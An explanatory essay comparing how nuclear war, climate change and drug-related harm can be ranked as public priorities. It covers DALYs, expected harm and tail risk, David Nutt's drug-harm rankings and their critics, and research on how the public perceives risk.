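# Ranking nuclear war, climate change and drug-related harm as public priorities

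## Three kinds of harm and the terms used to compare them

Governments set public priorities whenever they write a budget, by deciding which problems get money, staff and political attention first. Economists, risk analysts and charitable foundations have tried to do this more systematically by ranking problems against one another. Drug-related harm, climate change and nuclear war are hard to compare on one scale. Drugs kill people every year, in numbers steady enough for officials to plan around. Climate change builds up over time. Carbon dioxide emitted this decade will keep warming the planet for centuries, which means much of the damage lies ahead. Nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states has never happened and may never happen, but it could kill hundreds of millions of people.

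Risk planners would usually class drug-related harm and climate change as chronic risks, meaning continuous harms that build over years, and a nuclear exchange as an acute risk, meaning a discrete event that needs an emergency response. This distinction helps a minister choose which department should handle each problem, but dividing one budget among them also requires some measure of how bad each problem is. People measure this with several different quantities, often calling them all "risk".

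### Deaths and healthy years

Measured harm, the most familiar quantity, is death, illness or damage that has already occurred and that somebody has counted or statistically linked to a cause. Its simplest unit is the death. The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* puts deaths from all causes at 61 million in 2023. But a count of deaths gives a death at 25 the same weight as a death at 90, and it leaves out illness that makes people miserable for decades without killing them.

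Health researchers therefore also use the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. The main source of DALY figures is the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), a collaboration of thousands of researchers. Its newest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025), estimates the DALYs lost in 204 countries and territories for every year from 1990 to 2023.

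A DALY total is the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. Researchers calculate years of life lost by multiplying the number of deaths at each age by a standard life expectancy at that age. If the standard table gives a thirty-year-old another 58 years, a fatal overdose at thirty adds 58 DALYs. They calculate years lived with disability by multiplying the number of people who have a condition by its disability weight, a number between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as being dead). A hundred people who spend a year with a condition weighted 0.3 add 30 DALYs. When one person has two conditions, researchers multiply the shares of health that remain, so weights of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44 rather than 0.5.

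By this method, the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, about 65% of them through early death and 35% through disability. The choice of unit can change a ranking considerably. Headache disorders kill almost nobody, so a ranking by deaths would leave them out, but they account for 45.5 million DALYs, slightly more than HIV/AIDS at 45.1 million. Anyone who finds that absurd is objecting to the disability weights. Better data would not settle that objection, because the weights rest on a judgement about how bad it is to live with each condition.

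A list of diseases doesn't show what brought the diseases on, so the GBD collaborators run a second calculation for 88 risk factors, with smoking, high alcohol use and drug use as separate entries. They estimate how many people a factor exposes, how much it raises the chance of each illness, and the level of exposure at which the risk would be lowest. From these they work out the share of an illness that would vanish if everyone were at that lowest-risk level, which they call the population attributable fraction. In the simplest case, where a proportion *p* of the population is exposed and exposure multiplies the risk by *RR*, the textbook formula is

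*PAF* = *p*(*RR* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*RR* − 1)).

If 1% of people inject drugs and injecting makes a liver disease 21 times as likely (numbers invented for the example), the fraction of that disease due to injecting is 0.2 / 1.2, or one sixth. Multiplying the disease's total burden by one sixth gives the burden due to injecting. The 88 factors together account for nearly half of all DALYs, and high blood pressure alone accounts for 8.4%.

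### The worldwide drug toll

The standard worldwide estimate of drug-related harm comes from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), whose *World Drug Report 2026* attributes half a million deaths and nearly 30 million lost years of healthy life (DALYs) to drug use in 2023. *Half a Million Dead, One in Twelve Treated* (2026), by the journalist Stefan Anderson, gives more precise figures of 492,000 deaths and 29 million years. That is 0.8% of deaths in the WHO total and about 1% of DALYs in the GBD total, roughly what the world loses to interpersonal violence.

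Alcohol and tobacco are excluded from these numbers because they fall outside the drug treaties that give UNODC its mandate. Anderson compares the drug toll with around 8 million deaths a year from tobacco, sixteen times as many, and some 2.6 million from alcohol, five times as many. "Drug-related harm" can thus mean half a million deaths a year or more than ten million, depending on a legal boundary that has little to do with pharmacology.

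Direct deaths, such as fatal poisonings, accounted for only 172,500 of the half million. Liver disease caused by hepatitis C made up 46% of the total and HIV/AIDS another 15%, mostly from infections that people had picked up through needles years or decades before. A pathologist can find fentanyl in a body but can't trace a case of cirrhosis to a needle with the same confidence, so most of the toll depends on the kind of statistical attribution described above rather than a direct count.

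Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Global burden of amphetamine, cannabis, cocaine and opioid use in 204 countries*, used GBD data to estimate only the burden of drug use disorders themselves. They found 212 DALYs per 100,000 people in 2023, up from 169 in 1990 after adjustment for age. For a world population of about eight billion, that is some 17 million DALYs, well short of UNODC's 29 million. The gap is probably mostly due to different ways of counting, since a death from hepatitis C is assigned to drug use in a list of risk factors and to liver disease in a list of disorders. Opioids account for 154 of the 212 and cannabis for only 8, although cannabis has far more users. The burden also varies widely between countries. In the United States it was about 2,230 per 100,000, more than ten times the world rate, so a ranking that makes sense for the world's health budget could be quite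 wrong for an American one.

### What the count leaves out

Drugs are the only one of the three problems whose harm this kind of measurement captures almost completely, and even then there are gaps. The toxicology data behind the direct deaths come from 66 countries, mostly rich ones with working death registries, and Anderson concludes that the half million is probably a minimum. Kang and colleagues likewise warn that low figures in poorer countries may reflect stigma and weak surveillance. The figures are also out of date, since a report published in June 2026 gives deaths for 2023, and American deaths involving fentanyl have since fallen by more than a third. DALYs measure only health, so they leave out the theft, frightened neighbours and lost wages that can go with drug use, which matter a lot to the voters who want something done.

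The GBD covers climate change only in fragments. High temperature is one of its environmental risk factors, so researchers can estimate deaths on days hotter than the safest temperature, whether or not global warming made those days hot. The GBD counts flood deaths under "exposure to forces of nature", with no record of whether warming made the flood worse. Malaria caused 51.6 million DALYs in 2023, and if warming has pushed mosquitoes into new places, some of those DALYs are due to climate change, but the malaria total doesn't separate them. The Lancet Countdown, a research collaboration that tracks health and climate together, was set up to fill this gap, and its *2025 Report* (2025) warns that the health effects are getting worse. Both the GBD and the Lancet Countdown record past harm, so they can't include the harm that today's emissions will do in 2080.

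A future nuclear war is absent altogether. The GBD series starts in 1990, so even Hiroshima and Nagasaki fall outside it. The study can register mass killing, but only afterwards: the worldwide curve for injuries has a visible bump in 1994, largely from the genocide in Rwanda. COVID-19 is a more recent case of the same thing. It had no burden at all in 2010, and in 2023, after the worst had passed, people still lost 12.5 million years to the disability it causes. A health ministry that had set its priorities in 2019 by measured harm alone would have had no reason to spend anything on that disease. (It might well have had reason to spend on pandemics in general, but the reason would have had to come from somewhere other than last year's figures.)

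### Probability and the tail

Analysts compare events that haven't happened with current harms by using expected harm, which is the probability of an event in a given period multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a nuclear war would kill 200 million people and has a 0.25% chance of happening each year. The expected harm is 500,000 deaths a year, almost exactly the drug toll.

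At 0.25% a year, there is about a 78% chance that a century passes without such a war. In that case the measured harm would be zero for all hundred years, even though the expected harm would equal that of drugs throughout. A century without such a war is therefore the most likely outcome whether the risk is negligible or as high as the example supposes.

In the example, all of the expected harm from nuclear war comes from one rare and terrible outcome. Analysts use the term "tail risk" for the part of a risk that comes from unlikely but very severe outcomes. Drugs have little tail risk. Climate change has some, because it will most likely cause damage that societies could survive, but there is a smaller chance of much greater warming or of much worse effects from that warming.

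People disagree about whether tails deserve extra weight. Someone who goes strictly by expected harm will say that half a million deaths a year should count the same however they occur. But a catastrophe that kills many people at once also destroys the hospitals, harvests and governments that would have kept others alive, so the harm may grow faster than the number of people killed directly. This argument is sound, but it supports using a larger figure for the harm when calculating expected harm, not abandoning the calculation. A more serious problem is that the probability of war may be little better than a guess. If the true chance is a tenth of the assumed one, the expected harm falls from 500,000 deaths a year to 50,000. No plausible revision of the drug figures would change them that much.

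Perceived danger is how threatening people judge a hazard to be, whatever its recorded toll, and researchers measure it by asking them. It can affect measured harm. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of a session at the launch of the 2026 drug report, UNODC's research chief Chloé Carpentier listed a growing sense that cannabis is risky among the possible reasons why fewer adolescents in some rich countries use it. She added that nobody really knows the cause. Still, a government has some reason to care about what people fear, even when the fear doesn't match the toll.

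### Catastrophe and extinction

Two terms for the most extreme risks are easy to confuse. A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would seriously harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or, in the wider sense that philosophers use, of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

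Most catastrophes would not end humanity. An event that killed 800 million people would be the deadliest in history, but it would leave about as many people alive as there were in 2015. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, perhaps more, and the population eventually recovered. To kill everyone, a disaster would have to reach people on every continent and on remote islands, including those with stored food and those who grow their own. Modern cities depend on long supply chains in a way that medieval villages did not, so a smaller shock might do more lasting damage today. That is a good reason to doubt that recovery would be easy, but a much weaker reason to expect extinction.

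How much the difference between catastrophe and extinction matters depends on whom a ranking counts. If it counts only deaths, a disaster that kills everyone is about 11% worse than one that kills 90% of the world's people. If it also counts the people who would otherwise have been born, extinction is far worse, because at 100 million births a year, ten thousand more years of human history would contain a trillion lives, over a hundred times the number of people now living. On that view even a small chance of extinction can outrank everything else, and drug deaths, which have no plausible route to extinction, count for very little by comparison. Critics reply that nobody wrongs a person by failing to bring them into existence, or that guesses about the next ten thousand years are too unreliable to guide a budget. A health ministry that compares DALYs among its present citizens can ignore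 the distinction.

### Largest, next dollar, most urgent

Even people who agree on all these quantities can talk past one another, because "priority" may refer to any of three questions.

The size of a problem is its total harm, either measured or expected. Drugs cause far more measured harm than nuclear war and far less than high blood pressure.

Which problem deserves the next dollar depends on what extra money would change. By that test, drug-related harm may rank higher than its 0.8% share of deaths suggests. Of the 63 million people with drug use disorders, only one in twelve received any treatment in 2024, and about 7 million people who inject drugs have hepatitis C, which a course of tablets now usually cures. Economists often make this comparison with a benefit-cost ratio, the money value of a policy's benefits divided by its cost. For nuclear war, the ratio is easy to calculate but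 nearly impossible to check. In the invented example, a programme that cut the annual chance of war from 0.25% to 0.249% would save 2,000 lives a year on average, which would be excellent value at a few million dollars, but no observation could show whether the programme had reduced the risk by that amount.

Urgency depends on how much harm comes from waiting to act, so a small problem can be very urgent. Opium production in Afghanistan has fallen by 95%, and UNODC expects the remaining stocks of Afghan opiates to last perhaps until the end of 2026, after which dealers may switch to synthetic opioids that are often more harmful. Money for overdose antidotes and drug testing could therefore do more good before that switch than after it. With climate change, every year of delay adds harm, because each year's emissions add to a stock that later cuts do not remove. If the chance of nuclear war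 were the same every year, no year would be more urgent than another. But a crisis between two nuclear-armed states raises that chance, and there may then be only days in which to act.

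## The British ranking of drug harms, 2007 to 2010

Drug-related harm is the best measured of the three problems, so ranking drugs against one another should be easier than ranking them against climate change or war. A group of British scientists ranked drugs by harm in 2007 and again in 2010. Between the two rankings, the government sacked the man who led the work, and the argument that followed was largely about what such rankings are useful for.

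### A score out of three

Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 sorts drugs into classes A, B and C, in theory by how dangerous they are, and sets penalties by class. Possession carries up to seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C. David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs act on the brain, thought the classes had developed haphazardly and wanted to check them against evidence.

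In *Development of a rational scale to assess the harm of drugs*, Nutt, King and colleagues (2007) divided harm into physical harm, dependence and social harm, each with three items. Physical harm, for example, covered the immediate danger of a dose, the damage from years of use and the risks of injecting. Intensity of pleasure counted towards dependence, and so towards harm, on the reasoning that people go back to what they enjoy. Raters scored each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on all nine items, and the overall score was the unweighted average.

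Two groups rated the drugs. Questionnaires went to 77 addiction psychiatrists, and the 29 who replied rated 14 substances. A second group, with members from pharmacology, forensic science, law and the police, rated 20 substances over four meetings. This group used the Delphi method, in which each expert scores alone, sees everybody's scores, discusses the outliers and may then revise. The two groups' scores were similar.

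Heroin came first with an average score of about 2.8, followed by cocaine, barbiturates, street methadone and alcohol. Tobacco was ninth and cannabis eleventh. LSD and ecstasy, both in class A, came fourteenth and eighteenth. Class A contained three of the eight highest-scoring substances and three of the eight lowest, so a drug's legal class had almost no relation to how harmful the experts judged it to be.

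The ranking's weak point was that it gave every item equal weight. Tobacco had the highest score of any substance for long-term physical damage (2.9), but its average for physical harm was only 1.24 because nobody injects it and one cigarette does little. Alcohol's rank depended on how a missing item was treated. The published table marks injection as "not applicable" for alcohol, yet alcohol's average for physical harm works out only if that item counts as zero. Averaging the eight items that do apply would lift alcohol from fifth to about level with barbiturates in third place. Nutt and colleagues knew that a plain average works poorly for substances that are extremely harmful in only one respect, and they suggested multi-criteria decision analysis as a possible remedy.

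### Horse riding and the sacking

By 2009 Nutt chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which advises British ministers on how to classify drugs. That January, his short article *Equasy* (Nutt, 2009; later reposted by the drug-reform network ENCOD, 2009) described a patient in her early thirties whose addiction to horse riding had left her with permanent brain damage and unable to work. Nutt called the addiction "equasy", short for Equine Addiction Syndrome. He wrote that riding kills about ten people a year in Britain and causes a serious injury about once in every 350 exposures, compared with about one in 10,000 for ecstasy. On those figures, riding is nearly thirty times as dangerous per occasion.

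The numbers are rough, because a ride and a pill are different sorts of "exposure" and a rate per exposure leaves out how many people ride or take ecstasy. A ban on riding would be easy to enforce and would prevent all the injuries, yet almost nobody wants one. Nutt asked why society tolerates one risk and punishes a smaller one, and that question doesn't depend on exact numbers. A fair answer is that people count the pleasure of riding as a benefit but not the pleasure of ecstasy. Nutt had to apologise for the article, according to the Australian medical magazine InSight+ (2011), but he kept his post.

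His tenure ended over a dispute about cannabis. Ministers had moved the drug from class B to class C, and in 2008 the Advisory Council reviewed the evidence and advised them to leave it there. Jacqui Smith, then Home Secretary, moved it back to class B. She cited public perception and policing priorities, and said that where there was doubt about the potential harm, the government must err on the side of caution.

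Nutt (2009) attacked that reasoning in *Estimating drug harms*, a lecture he gave in July and published in October. He said that people who smoke cannabis are about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas smoking tobacco makes lung cancer 20 times as likely. The government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis to prevent one case of schizophrenia. He thought that putting a drug in a high class whenever the evidence is doubtful would lead people to disregard the classes, and could push some of them towards worse drugs. Smith's appeal to public opinion was also weak. In a poll of 1,003 people for the Council, 58% wanted cannabis in class A or B, but 68% wanted either no penalty for possession or one no higher than class C's.

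Nutt also described a conversation he said he kept having with politicians. The politician says that nobody can compare the harm of a legal activity with that of an illegal one. Nutt asks why the illegal one is illegal, and the politician answers that it is harmful. Nutt asks how anybody could know that without making the comparison, and the politician repeats that nobody can make it.

In October 2009 Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed Nutt, saying that an adviser's role is to advise rather than criticise. The timing suggests that the lecture prompted the dismissal more than the horse-riding joke did, since Nutt had kept the job for nine months after the article and lost it in the month the lecture appeared in print. Nutt argued that a drug's class should reflect its relative harm, and that using it to send any other message made the law less useful as education. The two men were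 partly arguing about different things. Ministers have the last word on classification and can reasonably want advisers who don't campaign against their decisions, but that has no bearing on whether Nutt was right about cannabis.

### How multi-criteria decision analysis works

In the lecture, Nutt had recommended assessing drugs with multi-criteria decision analysis, a procedure that scores options on several criteria, weights the criteria and adds up the results. He pointed to its use in a two-year British public consultation on nuclear waste. After his dismissal he founded an independent committee of drug scientists, which applied the method to 20 drugs. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) reports the results. Lawrence Phillips, a decision analyst at the London School of Economics, has since run several similar exercises.

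The panel used 16 criteria. Nine concerned harm to users, such as death from overdose, dependence and the loss of relationships. Seven concerned harm to other people, such as injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost.

The panel first scores the drugs on each criterion. It gives the most harmful drug on its list 100 and scores the others in proportion, so a drug with 50 does half as much harm of that kind and a drug with 0 does none. The panel can use statistics for some criteria, such as overdose deaths, but for others it has little to go on except its members' experience.

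A score of 100 for overdose deaths and a score of 100 for environmental damage are not equally bad, so the panel then sets weights by a technique called swing weighting. The facilitator asks the members to imagine the harm rising from 0 to 100 on one criterion, then on another, and to say which rise matters more. The rise that matters more gets a weight of 100, and the panel sets the other in proportion to it. The 2010 panel gave deaths caused directly by a drug's toxicity 80% of the weight of deaths the drug causes indirectly, for instance through cancers, road accidents or HIV. After comparing criteria within each group, the panel compares the groups, then compares harm to users with harm to others, and finally rescales all the weights to sum to 1.

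A swing weight measures how much the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 100 on a criterion matters, rather than how important the criterion is in general. Death matters more than litter, but if the deadliest drug on a list killed two people a year, the swing from 0 to 100 on deaths would be small and might deserve a small weight. Both scores and weights therefore depend on which drugs are on the list.

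The last step is arithmetic. If *w*ᵢ is the weight on criterion *i* and *s*ᵢ is a drug's score on it, the drug's overall harm score is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ.

In an invented case with two drugs and three criteria, drug A is dangerous mainly to the person who takes it, and drug B is dangerous mainly to other people.

| | Fatal overdose | Dependence | Harm to others | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
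|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 100 | 100 | 20 | 76 | 52 |
| Drug B | 10 | 40 | 100 | 43 | 70 |

With the first set of weights, A's total is 50 + 20 + 6 = 76, and it appears much more harmful than B. The second set doubles the weight on harm to others and lowers the weight on overdose, so B's total becomes higher than A's even though the evidence about both drugs is unchanged. With the weight on dependence fixed at 0.2, the order reverses when harm to others gets about 49% of the weight.

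### What the 2010 panel found

Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. The order depends heavily on who bears the harm. Alcohol scored 46 points for harm to other people and 26 for harm to drinkers. Crack scored 37 points for harm to users and heroin 34, so both ranked above alcohol on that measure.

The panel gave harm to others 54% of the total weight and harm to users 46%. If the published subtotals are reweighted, alcohol stays first as long as harm to others gets more than about 31% of the weight. Below that, crack passes it. Someone who thinks the state has little business protecting adults from themselves would weight harm to others well above 54%, which would increase alcohol's lead. Someone who cares mostly about what happens to addicts could reasonably put crack or heroin first.

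The top of such a ranking usually depends less on the weights than the invented example suggests, because some drugs score as very harmful on nearly every criterion. When an American panel repeated the exercise in 2024, fentanyl came first, and it stayed first even when the researchers cut the weight on overdose deaths to zero.

### What the critics objected to

Three American researchers, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), thought that ranking drugs by harm was a mistake. *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* began by distinguishing harm per user from total harm, which the 2010 panel had blurred. Harm per user is what a drug does to a typical person who takes it. Total harm is, in the simplest version, harm per user multiplied by the number of users. Alcohol does far more harm to a country than cyanide because so many more people take it, even though cyanide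 is far more harmful to anyone who swallows it.

The 2010 panel scored harm to users per person and harm to others mostly as a total for the country, then added the two with weights of 0.46 and 0.54. Caulkins and colleagues gave the example of tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties. Both scored 37 for harm to users, but for harm to others tobacco scored 17 and GHB 2. Tobacco's overall score is therefore 0.46 × 37 + 0.54 × 17, or about 26, and GHB's is 19. Britain had 8.5 million smokers and about 50,000 GHB users, a ratio of 170 to 1, and few people would believe that tobacco does only a third more harm to the country.

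This objection is correct, and it also applies to alcohol. Scoring all harms per user would probably have put heroin or crack first, while scoring them all as totals would have widened alcohol's lead and moved tobacco sharply up the ranking. The published ranking mixes the two methods, so it doesn't quite measure either harm per user or total harm.

Another objection is that a weighted sum assumes the importance of one kind of harm doesn't depend on the level of another. Suppose that dependence and physical damage each have a weight of 0.5. A substance that people can't stop taking but that does no damage, a poison with no appeal, and a drug that is moderately addictive and moderately damaging would all score 50. Caulkins and colleagues compared the first to water and the second to arsenic, and noted that neither is much of a worry. A drug that both damages people and keeps them using it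 is more worrying. More complicated formulas can capture this, but they are harder for a panel to fill in and for a minister to follow.

Scoring drugs one at a time also leaves out how they affect one another. A government that banned every drug scoring above 40, for example, would ban crack (54) and allow cocaine (27), but the ban would achieve little because crack is fairly easy to make from cocaine powder. Users also mix drugs, and a change in the price of one can raise or lower demand for another.

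Caulkins and colleagues' main objection was that governments choose between policies, whereas a harm ranking compares substances. This would be a problem even if the scores were perfect. They wrote that the ranking would be the right guide if a genie offered to make the harm from one drug vanish. Changing a drug's legal status doesn't do that, and it may create new harms, as American alcohol prohibition did with gang violence in the 1920s. A banned drug may also do little total harm partly because the ban keeps the number of users down. A legal drug doing more total harm than an illegal one therefore doesn't show that their legal statuses should be swapped.

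Stephen Rolles, of a British charity that campaigns for the legal regulation of drugs, and the criminologist Fiona Measham made a related complaint in 2011 from another political direction. They described drug harm as "pharmacology translated through a complex prism of social, behavioral, and environmental variables", and they included the law among the things that change it. Heroin's score of 55, for example, partly reflects dirty needles, doses of unknown strength and theft to pay black-market prices. A reader who takes the score as a property of the chemical may conclude that heroin needs tighter prohibition, when prohibition causes some of the harm being scored. A critic published by TNI, an Amsterdam research institute, went further and argued that nobody can discuss a drug's harm apart from a particular kind of user, dose and setting. That seems too strong, because a panel can score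 a drug as people typically take it in one country in one year, provided everyone remembers that this is what the score describes.

Caulkins and colleagues proposed a table instead of a ranking. Each drug would have one row for its harms under the present law and another for its projected harms under a different law, and each kind of harm would have its own column. Ministers would see that heroin kills by overdose while cigarettes kill slowly through cancer and heart disease, and would decide for themselves how much weight to give each harm.

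### The replies

Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises the exchange that followed in the journal *Addiction*. Nutt admitted that his scale was imperfect but called it "good enough to be useful". He added that politicians are used to thinking in these terms because every classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point. The Canadian researchers Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall argued that most drug laws ignored evidence entirely, and that any government using even a flawed scale would make enormous progress. Caulkins and colleagues replied that the public's difficulty with several dimensions of harm was "a hurdle to overcome, not a restraint that needs to be accepted".

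Nutt had a reasonable case for using a single number. The law has to put each drug in a class, so somebody must weigh overdose against dependence and crime, and it is easier to challenge a panel that publishes its weights than a minister who keeps them private. That is a reason to have a score, but not to add harm per user to total harm when calculating it.

*A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* (2018), which Nutt co-wrote, addressed part of the criticism of the rankings by applying the same method to ways of regulating alcohol and cannabis instead of to the drugs themselves. The panel weighed the harms of use against the drawbacks of strict laws and the pleasure that users report, and it preferred state control of sales for both drugs. Its members had to predict the results of each policy, which is harder than scoring present harm, but they were comparing options a government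 can choose.

### Whether the order held

Panels elsewhere have since repeated the exercise with local lists of drugs, and alcohol came first in all but one.

| Place | Published | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2010 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 |
| European Union | 2015 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 50 |
| Australia | 2019 | Alcohol, then methamphetamine, then heroin |
| New Zealand | 2023 | Alcohol, then methamphetamine, then synthetic cannabinoids |
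| United States | 2025 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83, heroin 82, alcohol 73 |
| Canada | 2026 | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, nonprescription opioids 33 |

The *European rating of drug harms* reproduced the British result almost exactly, with every drug after crack scoring 38 or below. In *The Australian drug harms ranking study*, Bonomo, Norman and colleagues (2019) had 25 experts score 22 drugs. Alcohol scored highest for overall harm, and fentanyls for harm to users. When an additional analysis accounted for how many people use each drug, cigarettes rose from fifth place to second. The University of Otago's *Alcohol causes more harm than meth and other illegal drugs* reports that a New Zealand panel also ranked alcohol above methamphetamine, using criteria that added harm to later generations and spiritual damage.

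Crépault, Russell and colleagues (2026) made the biggest change to the method in *Drug harms in Canada*, which Nutt and Phillips co-authored. Their 20 experts met in Toronto in November 2024 and scored every criterion as total harm to the population, expressly to meet the objection that Caulkins and colleagues had raised in 2011. Tobacco rose to second place, as the critics' argument implied, and alcohol's lead widened to 34 points.

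The American ranking is the exception. Broman and colleagues (2026), in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms*, gathered 17 experts at Ohio State University in July 2024 and added withdrawal and legal consequences to the British criteria. Alcohol scored 73, almost the same as in Britain, but four other drugs scored higher. Some change at the top was to be expected, because fentanyl had not been a concern in Britain in 2010 but was at the centre of the American overdose epidemic by 2024.

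A comparison with Canada suggests that method matters too. Methamphetamine scored 84 in the United States and 19 in Canada, and cocaine scored 60 and 19. Canada also has a fentanyl epidemic, and the two countries' drug markets don't differ enough to explain gaps that size. The American panel, like the Canadian one, was meant to take account of the number of users. When some members asked to score severity and numbers separately, Phillips told them that earlier panels had judged both together, which is hard to reconcile with the Canadian paper's account of the British method. The American panel still gave tobacco 35 and crack 83, although smoking kills many times more Americans than crack does. Its members were probably thinking mostly about what a drug does to the person who takes it. The Canadians scored total harm more consistently, and because alcohol, with its millions of drinkers, was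 at the top of most scales, every illegal drug scored low by comparison.

The agreement between panels is weaker evidence of validity than it looks. Broman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between their scores and the British ones, and correlations of 0.72 to 0.89 with the European, Australian and New Zealand rankings, which they take as a sign that the results are valid. But *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (2026) notes that one senior author took part in all five of the expert rankings from 2007 to 2023, which probably made them more alike. Phillips facilitated both the American and the Canadian conferences. The panels had different members but used largely the same criteria, and often the same advisers.

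Broman and colleagues also regard the panel's scores of 32 for cannabis and 82 for heroin as support for moving cannabis to a milder category in American federal law, which puts both drugs in its strictest category. The 32 describes cannabis under the present laws and doesn't predict how much harm it would do after a change. That may not matter much here, because Caulkins and colleagues themselves expected legalisation to increase the use of cannabis less than that of cocaine, as cannabis was already cheap and easy to get.

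## Why experts and the public rank hazards differently

When Jacqui Smith overruled her advisers on cannabis, one of the reasons she gave was public perception. Perceived danger often differs from the recorded toll, and psychologists have spent about fifty years measuring the gap and arguing over its cause. If people fear the wrong things because they have the numbers wrong, a government can correct the numbers and take little notice of the fear, but it has less excuse to ignore people who have a fair idea of the numbers and care about other things as well.

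### Misjudged causes of death

For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues arranged 41 causes of death in 106 pairs. The causes ranged from smallpox, which had killed no American since 1949, to heart disease. The researchers asked 111 students in Oregon and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely.

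Most people chose correctly when one cause killed at least twice as many as the other, but some errors were huge. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents together, yet only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members picked strokes. On average, the students judged accidents to be 25 times as common a cause of death. They also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

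People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, so their estimates covered a narrower range than the true figures. They also overestimated some causes and underestimated others that were equally common. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained this partly by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how often something happens by how easily examples come to mind. Murders, for example, come to mind more easily than deaths from diabetes. Warning people about the bias didn't help them avoid it.

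Lopsided news coverage is one possible explanation. In 2025 Hannah Ritchie and colleagues at Our World in Data compared American deaths with coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of deaths from the 15 causes they studied but 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism took up more than half of it. This coverage may not distort people's beliefs, however. TUM (2024), the Technical University of Munich, reported that the psychologist Thorsten Pachur had traced the standard view of media influence back to the 1978 study alone. Pachur found that deaths among people's own acquaintances shaped their estimates more than coverage did. Such deaths can help people judge the risk of strokes and perhaps overdoses, but not the risk of a war between two nuclear powers.

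The 1978 list of causes of death did not include war, climate change or a separate entry for drug overdoses. Lichtenstein and colleagues deliberately left out causes whose death counts varied widely from year to year. This was sensible because they needed reliable figures to check people's answers against, but it removed the hazards with the most tail risk.

### Dread and the unknown

Better estimates of deaths would close the gap between expert and public rankings only if people meant "deaths per year" when they called something risky. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from death statistics what risks people accept. He assumed that society had found a roughly right balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, and he concluded that people tolerate voluntary risks, such as skiing, about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff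 and Lichtenstein doubted that assumption, so they asked people directly, as they describe in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*.

Their respondents rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies, from alcohol to X-rays. They gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item they judged three times as risky got 30. In *Rating the Risks*, the same researchers compared League members, students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, the business club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it twentieth.

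The researchers found estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk scores followed those estimates closely, with a correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlations for the three lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62. Lay people's ignorance of the death tolls explained only part of this difference. When asked to estimate deaths, they came fairly close to the technical figures, but their risk scores did not closely follow their own death estimates.

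To find out what else those scores reflected, the researchers asked respondents to rate each item on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, whether the people exposed understand the risk, whether scientists do, whether skill can avert it, whether the risk is new, whether it kills many people at once, whether people dread it, and whether a mishap is likely to be fatal. Ratings on different scales were often correlated. For example, risks that seemed involuntary also tended to seem uncontrollable.

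The researchers reduced the nine scales to a smaller number with principal components analysis. If *z*ₖ is an item's average rating on scale *k*, standardised so that all the scales have the same spread, the method finds the weights *a*ₖ for which the combined score

*F* = *a*₁*z*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂ + … + *a*₉*z*₉

varies most from one item to another, with the squared weights summing to 1. It then finds another combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining variation. Finally the researchers rotated the two axes until each scale counted heavily towards one and as little as possible towards the other. Two factors were enough to summarise the nine scales.

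The researchers named one factor "dread", which combined gut-level fear, the chance of mass death and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal. They named the other "unknown", which covered risks that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In later studies, dread was also associated with lack of control and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. An item's scores on the two factors place it on a map, but dread better predicts people's views. The higher an item's dread score, the riskier people think it is and the more strictly they want the government to regulate it.

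The original 30 hazards did not include nuclear weapons, illegal drugs or fossil fuels. The closest items were nuclear power, alcohol, and electric power, for which the instructions mentioned the risks to coal miners. Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. When the researchers later used a longer list, nuclear weapons scored among the highest for dread. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suspected that nuclear power had a bad reputation partly because it resembled nuclear war.

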